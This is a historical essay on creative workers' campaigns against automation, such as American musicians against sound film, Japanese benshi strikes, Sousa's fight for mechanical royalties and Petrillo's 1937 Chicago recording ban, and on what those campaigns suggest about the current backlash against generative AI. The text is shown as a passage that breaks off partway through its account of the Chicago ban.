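# What past revolts by creative workers against automation predict about the backlash against AI

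## The campaigns, the technologies and the meaning of public legitimacy

Since the nineteenth century, machines have taken over some of the paid work of artists and performers, such as painting portraits, engraving pictures for magazines and playing in cinema orchestras. Displacement is the loss of paid work to a machine or a copy. Some displaced workers organised. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of professional musicians in the United States and Canada, ran an advertising campaign in 1930 against "canned music", its term for recorded music that replaced live players, and in the 1940s it twice stopped its members from making records. The Musicians' Union (MU), its British counterpart, spent decades bargaining over how many records the BBC could play. Others, including wood engravers, mostly put up little resistance.

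Generative AI, software that produces new text, pictures, music or video after training on existing examples, has renewed interest in these disputes. Musicians, illustrators, writers and actors have raised objections similar to those of their predecessors, and people on both sides use the older cases to predict what will happen.

| Technology | When it spread | Whose paid work it threatened |
|---|---|---|
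| Photography | From 1839 | Portrait painters, later illustrators |
| Halftone printing, which breaks a photograph into dots that a press can print | 1880s to 1900s | Wood engravers, press illustrators |
| Player piano and phonograph | 1890s to 1920s | Composers, who at first earned nothing from the copies; theatre musicians |
| Sound film | 1926 to early 1930s | Cinema musicians, some silent-film actors |
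| Radio and jukebox records | 1920s to 1940s | Radio orchestras, bands in bars and dance halls |
| Synthesizers and drum machines | Late 1960s to 1980s | Session musicians, theatre orchestras |
| Generative AI | From about 2022 | Composers, session musicians, illustrators, writers, actors |

A list like this, of technologies that caught on, can't show how often objections succeed, because it would leave out any technology that a campaign had stopped. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), who work at Stability AI, a maker of generative software, come close to saying in *Music and Artificial Intelligence* that people always complain and always get used to it. They note that the poet Baudelaire attacked early photography and later sat for photographic portraits. But they also report that people lost work to machines the public came to accept: photography hurt portrait painters, records displaced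 musicians who had played live on air, and synthesizers and drum machines cut demand for session musicians, the freelancers whom producers hire by the recording.

Some technologies eliminate far more work than others. According to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, the player piano did little harm to concert pianists or music teachers and created some new jobs in recording and punching the rolls. Sound film did more harm. Izod's *Screen Tests* cites figures that the secretary of the MU's Glasgow branch kept for Scotland. In September 1929, when 14 Scottish cinemas had sound equipment, 70 musicians were out of work. A year later, when only 27 cinemas had yet to convert, the number was between 480 and 500. A likely reason for the difference is that most player pianos went into homes where nobody had been earning a wage at the keyboard, whereas sound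 film went into cinemas that employed musicians every night.

### Machines that copy, imitate and generate

A copying machine reproduces something a particular person made. In an early player piano, the operator pumped a treadle to push air through holes in a paper roll, and each hole triggered a note of somebody's composition. Records and film soundtracks store a performance, so musicians can play once and be heard in any number of rooms. Live music sent by wire can also reach many rooms. Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* records that in 1931 the Wired Music Company piped a three-piece band at New York's Barclay Hotel into more than fifty hotels and restaurants.

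When a technology copies a work, an identifiable person can ask for payment, though the law does not always require it at first. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that piano rolls were "parts of a machine" and not covered by copyright. Composers got nothing for them until the next year, when Congress required royalties on rolls and records.

An imitating machine makes the sound of an instrument without reproducing anyone's performance. Pinch and Trocco, in *Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*, describe how engineers, beginning with Robert Moog, worked for years to make the synthesizer sound more like conventional instruments, until the two were indistinguishable for most purposes. The Beatles used a Moog as a French horn on "Maxwell's Silver Hammer". No horn player had recorded the part, so a horn player lost the booking and none could claim a royalty. In May 1982,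 after Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizers in place of several orchestral players, British musicians brought a motion against devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", as MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* recounts. Someone still had to play the synthesizer, though, so part of the work passed from one musician to another.

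Generative AI systems produce new work after training on existing work. Suno, an AI music company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, turns a written prompt into a finished song. Engineers build such a system by running recordings through a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, while a training procedure changes the numbers until the output has the patterns of the recordings. Suno acknowledged in court that it had used "tens of millions of recordings" and argued that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses without permission. A generated song need not copy any of those recordings, so musicians have to object to the training instead. A great many people have that grievance, but hardly any can point to bars of music in the output that are theirs.

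The player piano, which Scientific American calls the closest historical parallel to AI, is only a partial one. It was marketed in a similar way, with a 1909 advertisement offering music "without the least preparatory study". Congress could require a payment for each piano roll because the rolls could be counted. That remedy is hard to apply to AI because a generated song draws on millions of recordings in proportions that nobody can readily measure.

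The categories also overlap. The Mellotron, a keyboard that plays loops of taped notes, uses copies to imitate an orchestra. Suno markets its Studio product as a way to get matching instrument tracks without "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", the same threat that synthesizers posed earlier. A digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness, is the output of a generating machine, but it wrongs one identifiable person, as a copy does. Photography fits the categories poorly because a camera copies the sitter, and the painter loses only the commission.

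### What public legitimacy means

Public legitimacy is the widespread view that a practice is proper and acceptable. A machine can be lawful and sell well without it. The usual starting point is *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), in which the American sociologist Mark Suchman defined an organisation's legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" to keep legitimacy separate from status and reputation. The change matters for music because a listener can find AI songs dull and still see nothing improper in them.

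Suchman distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, the main reason to buy a player mechanism was that it let a family with a piano but no pianist hear ragtime at home.

Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that a practice is right. In August 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which regulated American broadcasting, required stations to describe every record or piano roll as such when they announced it. Stations could still play records, but they could no longer let listeners believe that a band was in the studio.

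A practice has cognitive legitimacy when people can make sense of it and, in time, when it no longer occurs to them to question it. New musical machines often lack it at first. One question in *Instruments and Innovation* (2015) is whether an audience should applaud when the performer is a machine. When Moog took a synthesizer onto the "Today" show, the electricians' and musicians' unions disputed who should switch it on, because nobody had settled whether it was an electrical device or an instrument. Film sound passed that stage long ago. Almost everyone alive today grew up with it, as the website Live Music Exchange notes in its introduction to Izod's article.

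Deephouse and colleagues add a regulatory criterion, conformity with rules and law. They also explain why legitimacy matters in practice. Many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds, and organisations whose legitimacy is in dispute are monitored more closely and have less freedom to act. The two most obvious ways disapproval could limit AI are therefore lost customers and closer regulation. But the review's evidence comes mostly from organisations such as hospitals, banks and charities, and a technology that thousands of companies use may behave differently.

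People may also disapprove of a technology without acting against it. Researchers have mostly assumed that people act on their judgements of what is proper, and *From Judgment to Action* (2026) examines that assumption. Suno's figures are a reason for caution about it. In February 2026 the company announced two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, while its dispute with Universal and Sony was still running.

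### Four possible outcomes of a campaign

A campaign can stop a technology, delay it, change the terms on which producers use it, or change nothing.

Stopping means that producers give the technology up. No campaign achieved that for anything in the table, though some won local or temporary halts.

Delay means the technology arrives later, or spreads more slowly, than it otherwise would have. British radio is a long-running example. Cloonan's *Getting the Needle* describes formal agreements between the BBC and PPL, the record companies' licensing body, that fixed how much recorded music the BBC could use and what it paid. Limits of this kind lasted from the mid-1930s to the late 1980s. Delay is hard to prove because it requires guessing what would have happened anyway. The AFM's 1942 recording ban, for instance, began four months after the War Production Board cut record makers' supply of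 shellac by 70 per cent.

A change of terms leaves the machine in place but requires payment, consent, credit or labelling. The royalties of 1909 were a form of payment, and the announcement rule of 1927 was a form of labelling. Payment can also come as jobs. Between 1912 and 1916 the AFM authorised its local branches to demand that theatres hire members to operate any mechanical instrument that replaced all or part of an orchestra. In 1928 Chicago radio stations agreed that only AFM members would put records on the turntable.

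The British motion to ban synthesizers appears to have changed nothing in practice. Accounts of its status differ. *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022) traces it to a meeting of the union's Central London branch, while MusicRadar describes a ban that formally remained in place until 1997. MusicRadar could find no report of anyone enforcing it. In a magazine interview archived by muzines, the union's general secretary counted synth players and operators of the LinnDrum, a drum machine, among its session musicians.

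These outcomes can occur together, as in the BBC agreements, which both limited the use of records and required payment for them. They also describe only what happens to the technology, since a union can win a royalty and most of its members can still lose their jobs.

### Two things called "AI backlash"

The backlash against AI includes creative workers, who strike, sue and make contract demands, and a wider public that objects to AI in opinion polls, in what it buys and at the ballot box. The two groups can want different things. Ron Gubitz, who directs the Music Artists Coalition, told Scientific American that "We're not anti-AI"; musicians want to know how companies use their work, to be able to refuse, and to receive fair pay. A musician who gets those terms may be content for AI to spread, but someone who fears for their office job or for human safety gains nothing from them.

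Audiences can also have opposing interests. Households enjoyed the player piano, but it earned composers nothing before 1909, so on Suchman's pragmatic test households had good reason to approve of it and composers had good reason to disapprove. Deephouse and colleagues make the general point that different audiences apply different criteria, which sometimes conflict.

The public may also not notice a dispute, even one that disrupts creative workers' incomes. At the end of 1940 most American broadcasters stopped playing songs from ASCAP, the society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, in a dispute over fees. ASCAP music had recently made up about 80 per cent of the music on the networks' unsponsored programmes. Yet in a poll in Philadelphia in mid-January 1941, fewer than a third of respondents knew of the ban. The poll covered only one city, a couple of weeks into the ban,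 and the dispute did not concern automation.

Workers can win without the public's attention if they hold a control point, something a producer needs and a campaign can withhold, such as labour or a licence. A record company in 1942 needed musicians whether or not its customers cared about them. The public can use purchases and votes, but these count only when many people use them in the same direction, and people may do so for reasons unrelated to art. For example, a town's refusal of a data centre permit does not by itself restore any illustrator's commissions.

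Creative workers are also divided among themselves. Synthesizer players, many of them MU members, answered the 1982 motion by founding a Union of Sound Synthesists. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi now uses Suno to make snippets in the style of different eras, instead of the samples from old records that hip-hop producers have traditionally used.

The older record consists mainly of workers' campaigns, so it is most useful for predicting what unions and rights holders can expect from AI companies. It is a weaker guide to the wider public, the audience that both sides were trying to keep in most of these disputes. The MU's journal acknowledged the public's power in July 1925, about three years before sound film reached Britain: "No organisation can stand against the public tastes, caprice, and fashion".

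## Theatre musicians against sound film, 1926 to 1937

Joseph Weber, the AFM's president when sound film arrived, agreed with the British journal that public taste would decide the matter, and he thought the union could change that taste. From late 1929 to the end of 1931, the union bought advertisements in hundreds of newspapers urging people to demand live orchestras in their theatres. About three million people signed a coupon in support, but the orchestras still disappeared.

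The fullest account is Robert Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), for which he read every issue of the union's monthly newspaper and interviewed officials and working musicians.

### Theatre jobs before and after sound

Cinemas had created most of the jobs that sound film destroyed. Leiter reports that before cinemas, most theatre work for musicians was in about 200 orchestras averaging eight men each. According to the AFM's journal, International Musician (1931), early film exhibitors tried to do without music, but audiences missed the usual glamour of the theatre. Exhibitors began hiring musicians, and the number employed in theatres grew tenfold. By 1926 about 22,000 musicians played in theatre pits. They made up nearly a fifth of the union's members and held the steadiest jobs in the trade.

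In 1926 Warner Brothers showed New York audiences the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. Fox followed in 1927 with Movietone, which recorded the sound on the film strip. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an estimate of what happened next in August 1931, and *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes it at length.

| Year | Musicians employed in US theatres | Source |
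|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | Leiter |
| 1928 | About 20,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1929 | Over 19,000 | Leiter |
| 1930 | Under 14,000 | Leiter |
| After two years of rapid conversion | About 10,000 (9,885 displaced) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1934 | 4,100 | Leiter |

The bureau thought its national figure, a loss of about half, was consistent with the union's records for New York City, where theatre jobs fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. Leiter also writes that employment had hovered around 5,000 "since 1930". That can't be true of 1930, when by his own account nearly 14,000 players still had work. The bureau probably measured employment about halfway through the decline.

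Claims from the time about unemployment vary much more. In the autumn of 1929, Weber estimated that 10,000 were jobless, in an interview reported by TIME's *Music* column. *Charge That Sound Dehumanizes Music Is Answered by Industry* (1929), in the cinema owners' trade weekly Exhibitors Herald-World, gave 5,000, soon to be 7,000. The same year, New York's Musical Mutual Protective Union claimed 35,000, according to *Labor Troubles*, a study of the film unions in these years. That is more than the total number of theatre musicians in the country by any of these counts.

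### What a theatre owner saved

Leiter's figures show why owners replaced their orchestras so quickly. Fifteen players at an average of $60 a week cost $900 a week, or $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a house of 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost $13,500 to $15,000, which an owner who dismissed the orchestra recovered in 15 to 17 weeks. For a house of about 1,000 seats, the equipment cost $9,000, which took ten weeks to recover if the house had employed fifteen players and thirty weeks if it had employed five.

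The sum omits the conductor's salary, which would increase the saving, but most of its other omissions would reduce it. Sound added work in the projection booth, where someone had to keep the disc in step with the picture and adjust the volume during the show. *Labor Troubles* describes a settlement in Minneapolis that gave the State Theater's projectionists $150 a week each and added a second operator to every shift. If a large house ran two shifts on those terms, the two extra operators would cost $300 a week. The saving would drop to $600 a week, and the owner would need up to 25 weeks to recover the outlay. Some owners also had to buy out a contract or pay an idle orchestra. Seven weeks of idle pay, which one St. Louis theatre agreed to, would add $6,300 and extend the period to about 36 weeks. Interest and any rise in film rentals would extend it further.

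Even so, the owner came out ahead within a year or so, and a pay cut could hardly have made up the difference in cost. With the $15,000 spread over five years and the two extra operators included, sound cost about $360 a week. Fifteen players would have had to work for $24 a week each to match that, and they still couldn't have provided spoken dialogue.

Sound also seemed to bring in customers. Fox's general manager, Winfield Sheehan, said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before.

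### Why Weber refused a recording ban

The union had possible leverage over sound film because AFM members were playing the music on the soundtracks. Several of its branches, called locals, wanted members to stop, and the St. Louis local pressed hardest. The national conventions of 1928 and 1929 sided with Weber and rejected the idea.

Weber thought that no union could block a technology permanently, and that a union choosing "to set its face against progress" would destroy its own usefulness. Film companies could also guarantee annual salaries to musicians who left the union, and he expected many qualified men to accept.

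Judging by Leiter's figures, the practical worry seems reasonable. Sound film created only about 200 recording jobs at $500 a week, which cost the studios around $100,000 a week in total. Theatres in 1929 were paying nearly $1 million a week to pit musicians. Companies such as Warner Brothers and Fox both made films and ran theatres, so they could have doubled every recording musician's pay and still saved a great deal by dismissing their pit musicians. They would also have had plenty of applicants. Hundreds of players travelled to Los Angeles hoping for studio work, so many that Weber let the local there turn away members transferring from other cities.

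The case for a ban was that few of those applicants were good enough to record. Leiter says the average pit player could not do the delicate work of recording, so the union needed the loyalty of a few hundred top players rather than all 20,000. But those few hundred had the most to gain from sound. Edward Smith, an official of the Los Angeles local, predicted that talking pictures would prove "a boon to musicians".

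James Petrillo, who led the Chicago local, was already arguing in 1929 that musicians differed from other workers displaced by machines because they made the recordings that replaced them. After succeeding Weber, he acted on this argument with the recording bans of the 1940s.

### The Music Defense League

Weber got money for propaganda instead of a ban. A 2 per cent levy on members had built a "Theatre Defense Fund" of $1.5 million by the end of 1928, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York local's magazine, *Allegro*, that summarises a chapter by the historian Robin Kelley.

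The first large advertisement appeared on 21 October 1929. It showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled, with a question about whether the substitution for real music was a success. Robots were topical because two show robots had recently been in the headlines, as Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) notes. In later advertisements the robot fed instruments into a meat grinder and courted the muse without success. In the last one, the robot was a nurse offering a child a dose of canned music.

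Early in 1930 the union announced the Music Defense League. Readers joined by signing and mailing a printed coupon. In doing so they declared their opposition to the elimination of "Living Music" from the theatre, but took on no obligation. The union reported 1,785,229 members after sixty days, and the total eventually passed three million.

Accounts of the campaign's size and cost differ, mostly because they describe different stages of it. Reports from October 1929 give about 600 newspapers and a budget of $500,000. Leiter counts 798 newspapers and 24 magazines for the whole campaign and puts the cost at nearly $1 million over two years. Black Gate estimates $1.1 million by the end of 1931, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* says only that the cost was over $500,000. The best estimate for the whole campaign is near $1 million, about what American theatres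 paid their musicians in one week of 1929.

The union presented the dispute as one about art. Leiter says its publicity avoided any suggestion of workers fighting machines and argued that mechanical music debased the art. Weber told TIME, "We are not trying to hinder the development of any industry." This gave cinema-goers a reason of their own to object, and it may have suited newspapers that were usually hostile to unions. But the union then had to win an argument about quality, which its opponents readily took up. The Capital Times of Madison, Wisconsin, judged in October 1930 that the robot's music was as acceptable as that of most local orchestras. A Montana paper thought people would go on preferring mechanical music because it was cheaper and reached isolated places. The film industry replied in Exhibitors Herald-World that sound film was bringing good playing to people who had never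 heard it, and that the lost jobs were "an economic problem" with no bearing on what was good or bad.

The overall press reaction to the campaign is uncertain. Leiter found many supportive editorials and attributed them partly to the union's spending on advertising space. Black Gate found that few columnists gave the campaign any chance. A newspaper could have supported the musicians and still expected them to lose.

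Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, by Allegro's figures. The League collected three million signed coupons in total, equal to one thirtieth of a single week's admissions in 1930. Admissions count regular customers many times over, so the League's share of cinema-goers was higher than one thirtieth. Still, signing was free, and the union had no way to turn signatures into lost ticket sales.

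The attendance figures are weaker evidence that people preferred recorded music, because anyone who wanted to hear actors speak got the recorded score too, and in most towns could not choose talking pictures with a live orchestra. The union's spokesman accepted that sound had made dialogue possible and objected only to theatres using it to replace their musicians. Many cinema-goers may have agreed. When a New York newspaper stopped six people to ask, five wanted the orchestras back. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits the coupons. It suggests that the public liked orchestras, but not enough to stay away from cinemas that had dropped them.

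Leiter says the League may have slowed job losses, though more than a quarter of the remaining jobs were lost in the year it was founded. The union's other publicity project, Living Music Day, ran in more than 120 cities. Local merchants advertised concerts in their shops, and union locals supplied the bands for free. A few engagements followed, but hardly any locals wanted to repeat it.

### Strikes in St. Louis and other cities

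Some locals struck or sued rather than wait for public opinion. In 1928 musicians struck in Des Moines and Omaha, and in Chicago 700 picketed during a three-day strike that managers had already sought injunctions against, as Variety's *Musicians Open Key Fight on Talkers in Chi* (1928) reported. In Seattle the musicians asked for a fifteen-piece orchestra, and the manager, who had offered to employ eight players, closed the theatre. In May 1929 the San Francisco local sued, without success, to stop a group of theatres from using sound equipment unless they also employed an organist or orchestra.

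Musicians in St. Louis held out longest. They first won seven weeks' full pay without playing while the Grand Central theatre showed Vitaphone films. Allegro dates this to 1927, and *Labor Troubles* seems to put it a year earlier. A longer strike followed. In February 1928 somebody bombed a theatre in East St. Louis, and the police blamed union activists. The strike ended in March, when the Skouras brothers, who owned the Grand Central, agreed to stop dismissing whole orchestras. They kept seven players there on a full week's wage to perform for two or three minutes between films.

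Each settlement lasted about a year, and the next was usually worse for the musicians. The 1928 contract provided for five musicians per theatre and cut their pay by $13 a week. In August 1929 the owners were again demanding a lower scale, according to The Film Daily (1929), and in December the musicians settled for what *Labor Troubles* calls a few face-saving concessions. In September 1930 the Skouras theatres dismissed their musicians before the contract expired.

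At the settlement that November, the musicians still had bargaining power where live acts needed accompaniment, but almost none where films carried their own score. Exhibitors Herald-World's *Hundred Musicians Get Work As St. Louis Strike Is Ended* (1930) reported that national representatives of Warner Brothers, Fox, Loew's and two other circuits agreed to employ 100 musicians for a guaranteed thirty weeks. Half of those jobs were at the Ambassador and the Fox, which at once announced that their stage shows would resume. Two of the other large cinemas took two players each.

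In 1931, Weber admitted that the union could no longer strike effectively because no theatre would have to close if its musicians refused to work.

### New York, 1936 and 1937

Local 802, the New York branch, had doubted Weber's strategy from the start. After Weber came to explain it in March 1929, a committee of ten instead proposed a 25 per cent increase in the price of recorded music and a royalty on talking pictures, with the proceeds going to a relief fund for musicians. The local also raised its joining fee to $100 and admitted no more than twenty new members a month.

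In the summer of 1936 the local tried direct action. Nearly 5,000 musicians, actors and supporters met at the Manhattan Opera House to demand the return of live performers to cinemas, and a union official proposed a boycott of neighbourhood theatres that employed no musicians. Members picketed across the city, and the local printed 50,000 buttons and handed out 10,000 placards for shop windows. It had dropped Weber's argument about art. In a letter to the New York Times it said it was fighting to re-employ people whom theatres had dismissed to increase their profits, and denied that this was "a fight against canned music".

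The campaign won nothing concrete. Committees visited theatre managers but secured no jobs. The picket lines thinned over the winter, and the city's other union leaders kept quiet. In 1937 the local concentrated on RKO, which ran 28 cinemas in the city and had converted vaudeville houses that used to hire musicians. Support among members was strong for about a week. Then the AFM's national convention rejected all fourteen of the local's proposals for restricting mechanical music, including a recording ban and action against the studios. The local was already paying for strike benefits and relief, and its leaders thought continuing would ruin it. On 8 July its board called off the strike.

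The New York musicians were trying to get back into theatres that had run without them for years, while the early St. Louis strikers had still been on the payroll and under contract. The New Yorkers could picket, but they had no jobs to strike from, so they had to rely on a boycott by audiences who had long since accepted sound.

### Sound film and the Depression

The Depression does not explain the first part of the collapse in theatre musicians' jobs, although *Labor Troubles* blames it for their losses. About 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work by the end of 1928, and at least 5,000 had lost their places by the time the first robot advertisement ran, days before the stock market crashed in October 1929. Cinemas were busier than ever and were hiring more projectionists, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed to sound. The union of stagehands and projectionists grew from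 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931.

After 1930 it is much harder to separate the effects of sound film from those of the Depression. Cinemas were now cutting back on other staff too. Ushers lost their jobs, and New York projectionists took a 25 per cent pay cut over two years. Some of the musicians who lost their jobs in these years would probably have kept them a little longer in better times, particularly in theatres that still put on stage shows. But the Depression does not explain why the jobs did not come back. By 1931 Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights* was the only major American film without a sound version, so there was almost nothing left for cinema musicians to accompany.

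The Depression hurt the musicians mainly by closing off other work. By 1929, symphony orchestras already had twenty applicants for every vacancy, whereas three years earlier a manager could hardly persuade a good theatre player to move. Radio was the only part of the business the Bureau found to be hiring more musicians. At its peak later in the 1930s, the government's work relief programme employed 12,300 AFM members, far more than the theatres did.

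### British cinema musicians

There is less British evidence on the cause. On 22 June 1931, labour exchanges in Great Britain had 4,478 wholly unemployed musicians registered. When a member of Parliament asked how far talking films were responsible, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, replied that no information was available (Hansard, 1931). The Glasgow branch's count of jobless musicians is better evidence, because it rose as Scottish cinemas converted to sound in 1929 and 1930. But the slump began in the same months, and nobody seems to have made an estimate like the American bureau's.

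The Variety Artists' Federation, a union of British stage performers, also appealed to the public. It asked people to boycott any all-talking programme whose management had "ruthlessly discharged" its musicians, artists and stage staff. This was a bigger request than the Music Defense League's, since supporters had to give up a night at the pictures. The appeal does not appear to have deterred many owners, who kept converting their cinemas to sound.

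### Japan's film narrators

Besides musicians, Japanese cinemas employed benshi, who stood beside the screen, told the story, spoke the characters' lines and commented on the action. Benshi were stars. People often chose a cinema for its narrator, and some benshi earned as much as film actors, according to Japan Society's *A Brief History of Benshi*. Film critics campaigned to get rid of them between about 1915 and 1925 but failed because audiences enjoyed them. Benshi are therefore a strong test of whether public affection can protect performers from a machine.

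According to Nakamura's (2017) study of Japan's prewar film unions, *戦前期日本の映画労働組合の変遷*, foreign talking pictures reached Japan in 1929, and cinemas began dismissing musicians. In 1931 distributors started to print Japanese subtitles on foreign films, so those films no longer needed a benshi, or live narrator. Benshi and musicians joined unions in large numbers. By 1933 somewhere between 12 and 27 per cent of cinema staff belonged to a union, compared with 7.5 per cent of all Japanese workers. The Home Ministry counted 23 labour disputes in the film business in 1930, 71 in 1931 and 180 in 1932. It attributed many of the 1932 disputes to sound film, and noted that some staff who expected to be dismissed had acted first to demand severance pay.

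Some strikers barricaded themselves in projection rooms. In Hiroshima in September 1932, strikers smuggled in balloons of tear gas and burst them during the show, and in Osaka in 1935 they smashed projectors. Most disputes ended with severance pay or a contribution to the strikers' costs, and few got anyone rehired. The disputes did not slow the conversion to sound. In 1932, the year they peaked, 23 per cent of Japanese cinemas had sound equipment, and a year later 51 per cent did.

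Japan changed to sound much more slowly than the United States, partly because of the benshi, who narrated silent films live. In 1933, 81 per cent of new Japanese films were still silent. Freiberg, in *Sound in Japan*, explains that film companies could take their time because silent films with live narration remained popular and profitable. *Early Japanese Sound Film Aesthetics at Shochiku and Nikkatsu* gives more weight to cost, since sound films reportedly cost three times as much to make and the industry relied on cheap, quick productions. On either account, the delay came from what audiences would pay for and what producers could afford. The brother of the film director Akira Kurosawa led a strike against the dismissal of benshi for foreign films, but it failed. Some of the dismissed narrators found work in radio, on the stage or in talking pictures.

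The Japanese unions were also badly divided, with more than a dozen competing in 1933, many of them attached to rival political factions. The largest was founded in December 1934 with 3,000 members but was down to 500 by the following September. That summer an unsigned article in a labour newspaper, probably by one of the union's officials, proposed that, to survive, the union stop organising around narrators and musicians, whom sound film was bound to eliminate, and recruit the ushers, projectionists and studio workers whom cinemas and studios would still need.

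## Composers, recording musicians and film actors who won payment for copies

Theatre musicians and benshi tried to keep copies out of the cinema. Other creative workers expected copies to spread, tried to get paid for them, and on the whole did better. American composers were the first to succeed. In 1906 a company could put a new march on a phonograph cylinder or piano roll without owing the composer anything. That June a joint committee of Congress held hearings on a bill that would have given composers control over such copies.

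### Sousa's campaign and the two-cent licence

John Philip Sousa, the bandmaster who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever", testified for the bill. He complained that a company would buy one copy of his sheet music and make a thousand or more discs or rolls from it (Warfield 2009, *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*). S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company answered that the company had paid for the sheet music and could use it as it liked. Cameron said that a man who patented a cornet and sold it to Sousa could not charge a royalty every time one of Sousa's players blew it.

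Sousa had reason to doubt that an appeal to fairness would move the public. In 1879, as a young conductor, he had made his own orchestration of Gilbert and Sullivan's *H.M.S. Pinafore* for a company that, like almost every American producer of the show, paid Gilbert and Sullivan nothing, and audiences had not minded. So at the hearings he also argued that the machines were killing amateur music, and that September he made this the main argument of a magazine essay.

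In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), Sousa predicted that children would stop practising once they could hear music without effort, and that amateurs would disappear, and music teachers with them. He asked whether mothers would leave lullabies to the phonograph and whether the national chest would shrink from lack of singing. He mocked "canned music" on camping trips, more than twenty years before the AFM built a campaign on the phrase. He left copyright until the end, though he admitted near the start that personal interest partly swayed him.

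The Talking Machine World's *Cromelin Replies to Sousa* (1906) reprints the answer that Paul Cromelin, vice-president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, gave in the same magazine. Cromelin compared Sousa to the people who had opposed the cotton gin and the sewing machine, usually from selfish motives. He welcomed the end of "the horrors of scales and exercises" and thought records would give talented people in remote places free singing lessons from great artists. The reprinted reply does not mention royalties, the issue before Congress.

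Newspapers noticed the same mismatch in Sousa's essay. One pointed out that his bill would make the companies pay but would not restrict the phonograph. Opponents also brought up his own recordings, since the Sousa Band had released several hundred by 1905. Sousa replied that the band recorded without him, which was nearly always true. It made some 1,770 recordings in all, and he conducted at only three sessions, none before 1906. Warfield allows that Sousa may have been sincere about amateurs, who also mattered to his income. His publishers sold the marches in versions for everything from full band to solo zither, and people who played them at home bought tickets to hear the band.

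In February 1908 the Supreme Court ruled against composers under the existing law. The case was about piano rolls of two songs by Adam Geibel, whose publisher argued that copyright protected a melody however it was heard. Justice William Day, in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the testimony indicated that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, so under this definition a roll was not a copy. Day accepted that the manufacturers might be using music they had not paid for, but said that was a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result but thought it gave copyright less scope than its purpose required. According to The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), the phonograph trade had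 ignored the suit when it began but now saw that the reasoning also covered records.

The Copyright Act of March 1909 gave composers a right over mechanical copies of new works. A composer could refuse to let anyone record a piece, but once he had allowed one recording, any other company could make its own by paying two cents for each roll or record. This was the first American compulsory licence, a legal rule that lets anyone copy a work in return for a fixed payment. Legislators wanted it because they feared a monopoly by the Aeolian Company, the leading maker of player pianos, which had been signing exclusive deals with music publishers because it expected the bill to pass.

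Composers therefore gained a right to payment but lost most of their power to refuse. Sousa had written that his name might appear less often in the record companies' catalogues if he ever got full control of his music. Under the Act, once he had let one company record a piece, he could not refuse the others. The Act also capped what he could charge, since a company that disliked his terms could take the licence at the legal rate. That rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time inflation had destroyed most of its value. Coin-operated machines could also play music in public without any payment to the composer unless the premises charged admission, an exemption that mattered a good deal once bars had jukeboxes. The difference between being paid and being able to refuse has come up again in disputes over AI training licences.

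### Why performers had no right to payment

The 1909 Act covered compositions. Musicians who played on records had no comparable right, but for twenty years few of them minded. Leiter thinks records helped musicians in this period by teaching more people to enjoy music, which made them want live performances. Musicians' problems began in the 1930s, when radio stations came to depend on discs.

The AFM tried to have every record labeled "for home use only", then encouraged musicians to sue stations that ignored the label. At first the musicians won. In 1937 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the bandleader Fred Waring could stop a station from broadcasting his records. But in 1940 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against another bandleader, Paul Whiteman. The judges held that any property right Whiteman had in a performance ended when the record went on sale, so a station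 that bought the record could broadcast it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

Other people with a stake in recorded entertainment did have legal claims. Composers could collect through ASCAP when a station played their songs. Film producers had held copyright in their pictures since 1912, and British record manufacturers could charge for broadcasts of their records. American performers would have needed a new act of Congress to gain a similar right. Their union had weakened its case by opposing ASCAP's right to collect while seeking the same right for its members.

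### Petrillo's argument and the Chicago ban of 1937

James Petrillo of the Chicago local wanted musicians to withhold their labour instead, which Weber had refused to allow when sound film arrived. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes a later version of Petrillo's argument that musicians, unlike other displaced workers, made the device that replaced them: "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator." Petrillo went on to say that a musician plays for a recording, and soon afterwards a radio station manager tells him he is no longer needed.

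This argument is good for musicians as a group but weaker for individuals. The players who recorded were a small, well-paid minority. Musicians who lost small-town café jobs to jukeboxes had usually never been inside a studio, and the AFM conceded that records by symphony orchestras did not displace live players. So the argument justified a refusal to record, but it also suggested that any compensation belonged to the musicians who had lost work. Most of them had not made the records, and this later split the union.

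In December 1936 Petrillo announced that from 1 February no member of the Chicago local could record without special permission from its board. He admitted that the work might simply move to other cities, but said that "someone had to start the move" and expected the other locals to follow. The ban lasted 18 months and cost Chicago musicians a quarter of a million dollars in wages, according to Leiter. It could not cut off the supply of records, because the companies could record elsewhere in the country.

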